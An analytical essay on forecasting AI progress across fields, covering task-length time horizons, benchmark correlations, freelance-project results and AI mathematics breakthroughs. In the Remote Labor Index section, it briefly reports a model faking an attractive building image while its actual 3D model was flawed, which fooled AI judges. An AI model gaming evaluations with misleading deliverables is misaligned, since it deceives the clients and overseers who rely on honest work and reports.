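The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Over five years, the length of task that models can manage would double 15 times if it doubled every four months, but only three times at the self-driving rate. In a field where models can now manage one-minute tasks, they would reach tasks of 32,768 minutes (about 14 weeks of full-time work) at the faster rate and eight minutes at the slower one. Knowing how far a field is behind coding is therefore of little use without knowing how fast it is improving.

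None of the nine benchmarks tested writing. METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Because few of the fields had short time horizons, METR couldn't tell whether fields that lag usually catch up or stagnate.

### Where longer doesn't mean harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. METR found that this isn't true in some fields. For example, video length barely affected how well models answered questions about a video, probably because a question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. METR therefore left out benchmarks on which most models had a β, the measure of how strongly success depends on task length, below 0.25.

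Ordinary office work may fail the same test. Mertens and colleagues surveyed text-based tasks from across the economy and estimated that making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of a usable answer by only 0.27. Their similar analysis of METR's original data gave 1.08. The difference changes what a doubling time means, as this table shows for a model that starts with a 60% chance of success on a task.

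| | METR's software tasks | MIT's office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times longer | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Chance of success on a task ten times longer | 34% | 53% |
| Doubling time of the task length models can manage | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Chance of success on the original task a year later | 80% | 68% |

The office tasks have the shorter doubling time but the smaller improvement. When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a slight rise in success at every length greatly increases the task length at which AI reaches any given success rate. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates because the doubling time could then be very short with almost no extra automation.

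The curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at tasks of about 100 hours. METR put the time horizons of the best models of that period at a few hours, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length is only 0.08 per doubling, well below the 0.25 that METR required before it would calculate a time horizon.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the flat curve. Removing METR's shortest tasks, some of which take seconds, only reduced METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Averaging over strong and weak models didn't explain it either, because the curves for nearly all individual models were also flat. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks mostly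 have definite right answers, while the MIT tasks are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills.

Unreliable ratings may explain some of the remaining difference. If raters judged correctly only 75% of the time, the true slope would be about 0.6, still well below METR's.

The slopes also differed by kind of work: 0.29 for computer and mathematical tasks, 0.18 for arts and media, and 0.14 for office support. For legal work, the researchers found no reliable relationship. Even the slope for computer tasks was much flatter than METR's, so the contrast isn't simply between coding and everything else. It probably depends largely on how the researchers set and judged the tasks. In a long software project where each step depends on the last, early mistakes cause later failures, which may not happen in a 700-word answer about a project that would take a person a week.

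So a forecaster can't infer the length of legal or editorial tasks a model can handle from its time horizon in software. It is safer to measure how often models succeed at a fixed set of tasks in each field, and how quickly that rate is rising.

### Models that are good at everything

There is better evidence for a shared cause. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A factor is an underlying quantity that researchers infer from correlations, much as psychologists infer general intelligence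 from people's scores on different tests.

Much of the correlation could come from release dates. Suppose newer models score higher on both coding and writing, but for unrelated reasons. If release date accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each, the scores will have a correlation of 0.75 across several years of models, but zero among models released in the same month. Epoch AI similarly warns that almost any test will rank models the same way if they were released years apart.

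Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicted. On 12 benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests had in common before the subtraction and 59.6% after it. With only 96 model versions to compare, the fall is too uncertain to distinguish from no change, but a large common factor remained.

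Zhu also tested whether benchmarks predict one another. Four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four, while release date and scale explained 46%. So someone comparing two models for office work can learn a good deal from their scores on other benchmarks.

The correlation between benchmark scores is less helpful for forecasting a field's progress. None of the 12 benchmarks is a dedicated test of writing, and a correlation between two skills doesn't show how fast either is improving. If every new model gains 20 points in coding and one point in writing, the two scores are perfectly correlated, although coding is improving 20 times as fast.

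The common factor also has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Models would improve at everything together in either case, but a field that developers neglect would still improve in the deep case and stay behind in the contingent one.

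Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent case. After the main factor, the largest pattern in the scores separated models that were good at agentic work but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models at the agentic end were nearly all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and the pattern was only borderline significant.

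Skills may also have become less correlated across models. Krakauer (2026) analysed models' scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. One factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. This drop would be expected if reasoning training helps some skills more than others. But the later group contained only four models, so the lower figure could easily be due to which models were included.

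Models seem to share a general ability that probably carries some progress from one field to another. The size of this effect is unknown, and nobody has measured it for writing.

### An acceleration in the fields people measure

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up since 2023. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures, then checked which best predicted the later results. For Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, two straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

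The fourth measure, WeirdML, is also a coding test, but it showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. But if coding progress can speed up under some conditions and not others, Epoch AI was right to be cautious about tasks whose answers are harder to check.

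The acceleration may also be partly an artefact of the tests used. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older tests do, and switching an index to sharper tests can make steady progress look faster. METR's time horizon might have the same flaw, since it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. This remains a conjecture, but it means the three measures may not independently confirm one another.

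Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up further, again in work that is easy to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it was very unsure of that figure. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

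AI that speeds up AI research could greatly speed up progress in many fields at once, because better research methods might help with any skill. But researchers still have to choose what to work on and be able to tell whether it worked. METR warned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### How the choice of benchmarks biases the forecast

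All these studies cover fields that have tests, and people build tests where answers are easy to score. Easy scoring also makes a task easy to train on. METR acknowledges this in its comparison of fields, and adds that researchers may choose subjects where they expect progress soon. A survey of benchmarks will therefore tend to show fast progress even if AI is improving slowly at most work.

Suppose there are ten fields. In five, answers are easy to check and the time horizon doubles every four months. In the other five, answers are hard to check and the time horizon doubles every 20 months. If all of the first five fields have a benchmark but only one of the others does, the median doubling time is four months across the benchmarks and 12 months across all ten fields. Adding more benchmarks with the same bias toward easy-to-check fields would make the four-month estimate look more certain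 without making it more accurate.

METR's results fit this pattern. Of the fields METR studied, self-driving improved the slowest and was the only one measured with real-world data instead of a benchmark. One case proves little, and driving differs from office work in many ways, including the consequences of a mistake. But it is a reason not to treat two to six months as the normal range for every field.

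In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to avoid the bias with an earlier round of Epoch's tests, which were based on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Tests like this take more work to grade, so there are few of them and they rarely go back far enough to show a trend.

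### A lagging field that moved quickly

The Remote Labor Index is one of the few tests that are hard to score and have results spanning more than a year. It gives AI agents 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

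When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The first result was a very poor basis for predicting that AI would be useless for this work for years. The threshold model helps explain why. If the quality of the agents' work follows a bell curve, quality rose by about one standard deviation as the share of acceptable projects went from 2.5% to 16.1%, and by about 0.8 as it went from 16.1% to 41.3%. The first gain in quality was at least as large as the second, but it added only 14 acceptable projects per hundred, compared with 25 for the second.

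Time horizons on software tasks would not have predicted these numbers. With METR's usual β of 0.6, GPT-5's time horizon of about three and a half hours implies a 26% success rate on 11.5-hour software tasks in the autumn of 2025, and the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 implies 68%. The best agents' success rates on the freelance projects were far below both figures, but they had closed much of the gap in the odds of success, which rose about sixfold in the software calculation and 27-fold on the index.

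This comparison is only rough because, according to 新智元, projects that take people longer are harder for AI in programming but not on the index. Still, it shows that a field that lags behind coding improved faster than coding for a year, which couldn't happen if the link between the two were fixed.

Some of the gain came from a better setup and bigger budgets. By July, one model made the product and another repeatedly inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other new models had a limit of $50. Clients benefit from these changes, but a forecaster can't assume that the next year will bring another change of the same size.

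Coding also contributed directly. The Decoder notes that the agents ran in coding tools such as Claude Code, which the testers had extended so that the models could operate graphical programs. Software can generate a floor plan, a chart or a 3D model, so an agent that writes better code can do more of this work. Coding ability helps much less with an essay, because code can't make an argument interesting.

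Models improved quickly on the index even though computers could not reliably check the results, which is some evidence against the strict view that AI improves only where they can. When the testers tried using AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. A rough check may be enough for progress, particularly if it ranks results correctly, as the AI judges did with the models.

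### From weak prose to limits in science

In Interconnects, Lambert instead uses models' weakness at writing to predict their progress in science. Because models write muddled chapters, he expected them to solve mainly the easier scientific problems, with people guiding them. He reasoned that a model can't keep building new ideas on its own muddled writing.

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 severely test this argument. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lambert published his essay on the day Anthropic reported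 some progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November, AI helped prove the hypothesis.

These were hard problems that people had tried to solve. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Anthropic reported that the central idea of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from an internal model with no human input. For Navier–Stokes, however, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI says it hadn't seen that work.

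Lambert's argument has failed as a general claim that models must learn to write a good chapter before they can do great science. Models can now write long proofs, which also require keeping many ideas consistent over many pages. Their poor chapters therefore don't show that they can't organise complicated material.

But Lambert made an exception for "any truly verifiable domain", and formal proof is the clearest example of one. The famous problems also had precise statements long before anyone tried models on them. A biologist who wants to know why a treatment fails may have to decide what to measure, wait months for the results and then judge whether the experiment was any good.

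The mathematics results are therefore still consistent with a narrower version of Lambert's argument. Weak prose may predict slow progress on problems that nobody has specified and no computer can check, because writing long non-fiction is such a problem. But prose may also lag because developers neglect it or because readers disagree about quality, and neither would hold back a laboratory with good instruments and money to spend. Better evidence would be a count of how often models choose a research question that experienced scientists agree, a year or two later, was worth asking.

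### Forecasting without a trend line

Many fields, including most writing, have no series of comparable results to extrapolate. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho had to forecast one such case. Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for Epoch's newsletter from supplied data, then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The result had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.

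Ho could use METR's trend as a guide for a separate task, rebuilding an interactive website, but found no clear trend for writing the article. Ho instead listed reasons for and against expecting progress. AI writing had improved over several years, and many of Claude's faults were in the data analysis and graphs, which better coding skills should fix. But prose is hard to score, and writing pays less than software. Ho put the number of American software jobs at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, and writing jobs at 350,000, with median pay of about $70,000. Multiplying these gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article well enough by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

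Ho admits that the numbers are guesses, but the method is useful because it splits the job into parts and applies the coding trend only to the parts that involve code. A forecaster could do the same for law, where progress in searching documents and checking citations may track progress in coding more closely than progress in advising clients does.

For the remaining parts, it is better to consider several rates than to pick one. Suppose models need six more doublings, a 64-fold improvement, before they are useful in some field. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that each doubling takes four months, as in software, a 30% chance that it takes eight months, and a 20% chance that it takes 20 months, as in self-driving. The wait would then be two, four or ten years. These probabilities are invented, but any honest set will give a wide range, and a single date would hide the 20% chance of a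 ten-year wait.

A year of measurement would narrow the range a great deal, because the three rates would produce improvements of 8, 2.8 and 1.5 times, which even a fairly crude test could tell apart. The test should use the same tasks each year and count near misses as well as passes. Length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty in writing, so there the forecaster would track how often readers prefer the model's work to the same set of professional pieces.

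Until such results exist, progress in coding is a reason to take the possibility of rapid improvement elsewhere seriously, but it can't be used to predict when that improvement will come. Slow progress so far is also weak evidence that a field will stay slow, since progress on the freelance projects picked up within 13 months. The most useful early signs of faster progress would be a better way to judge the work, heavy spending on it by a developer, or a new tool that lets models do more of it through code.
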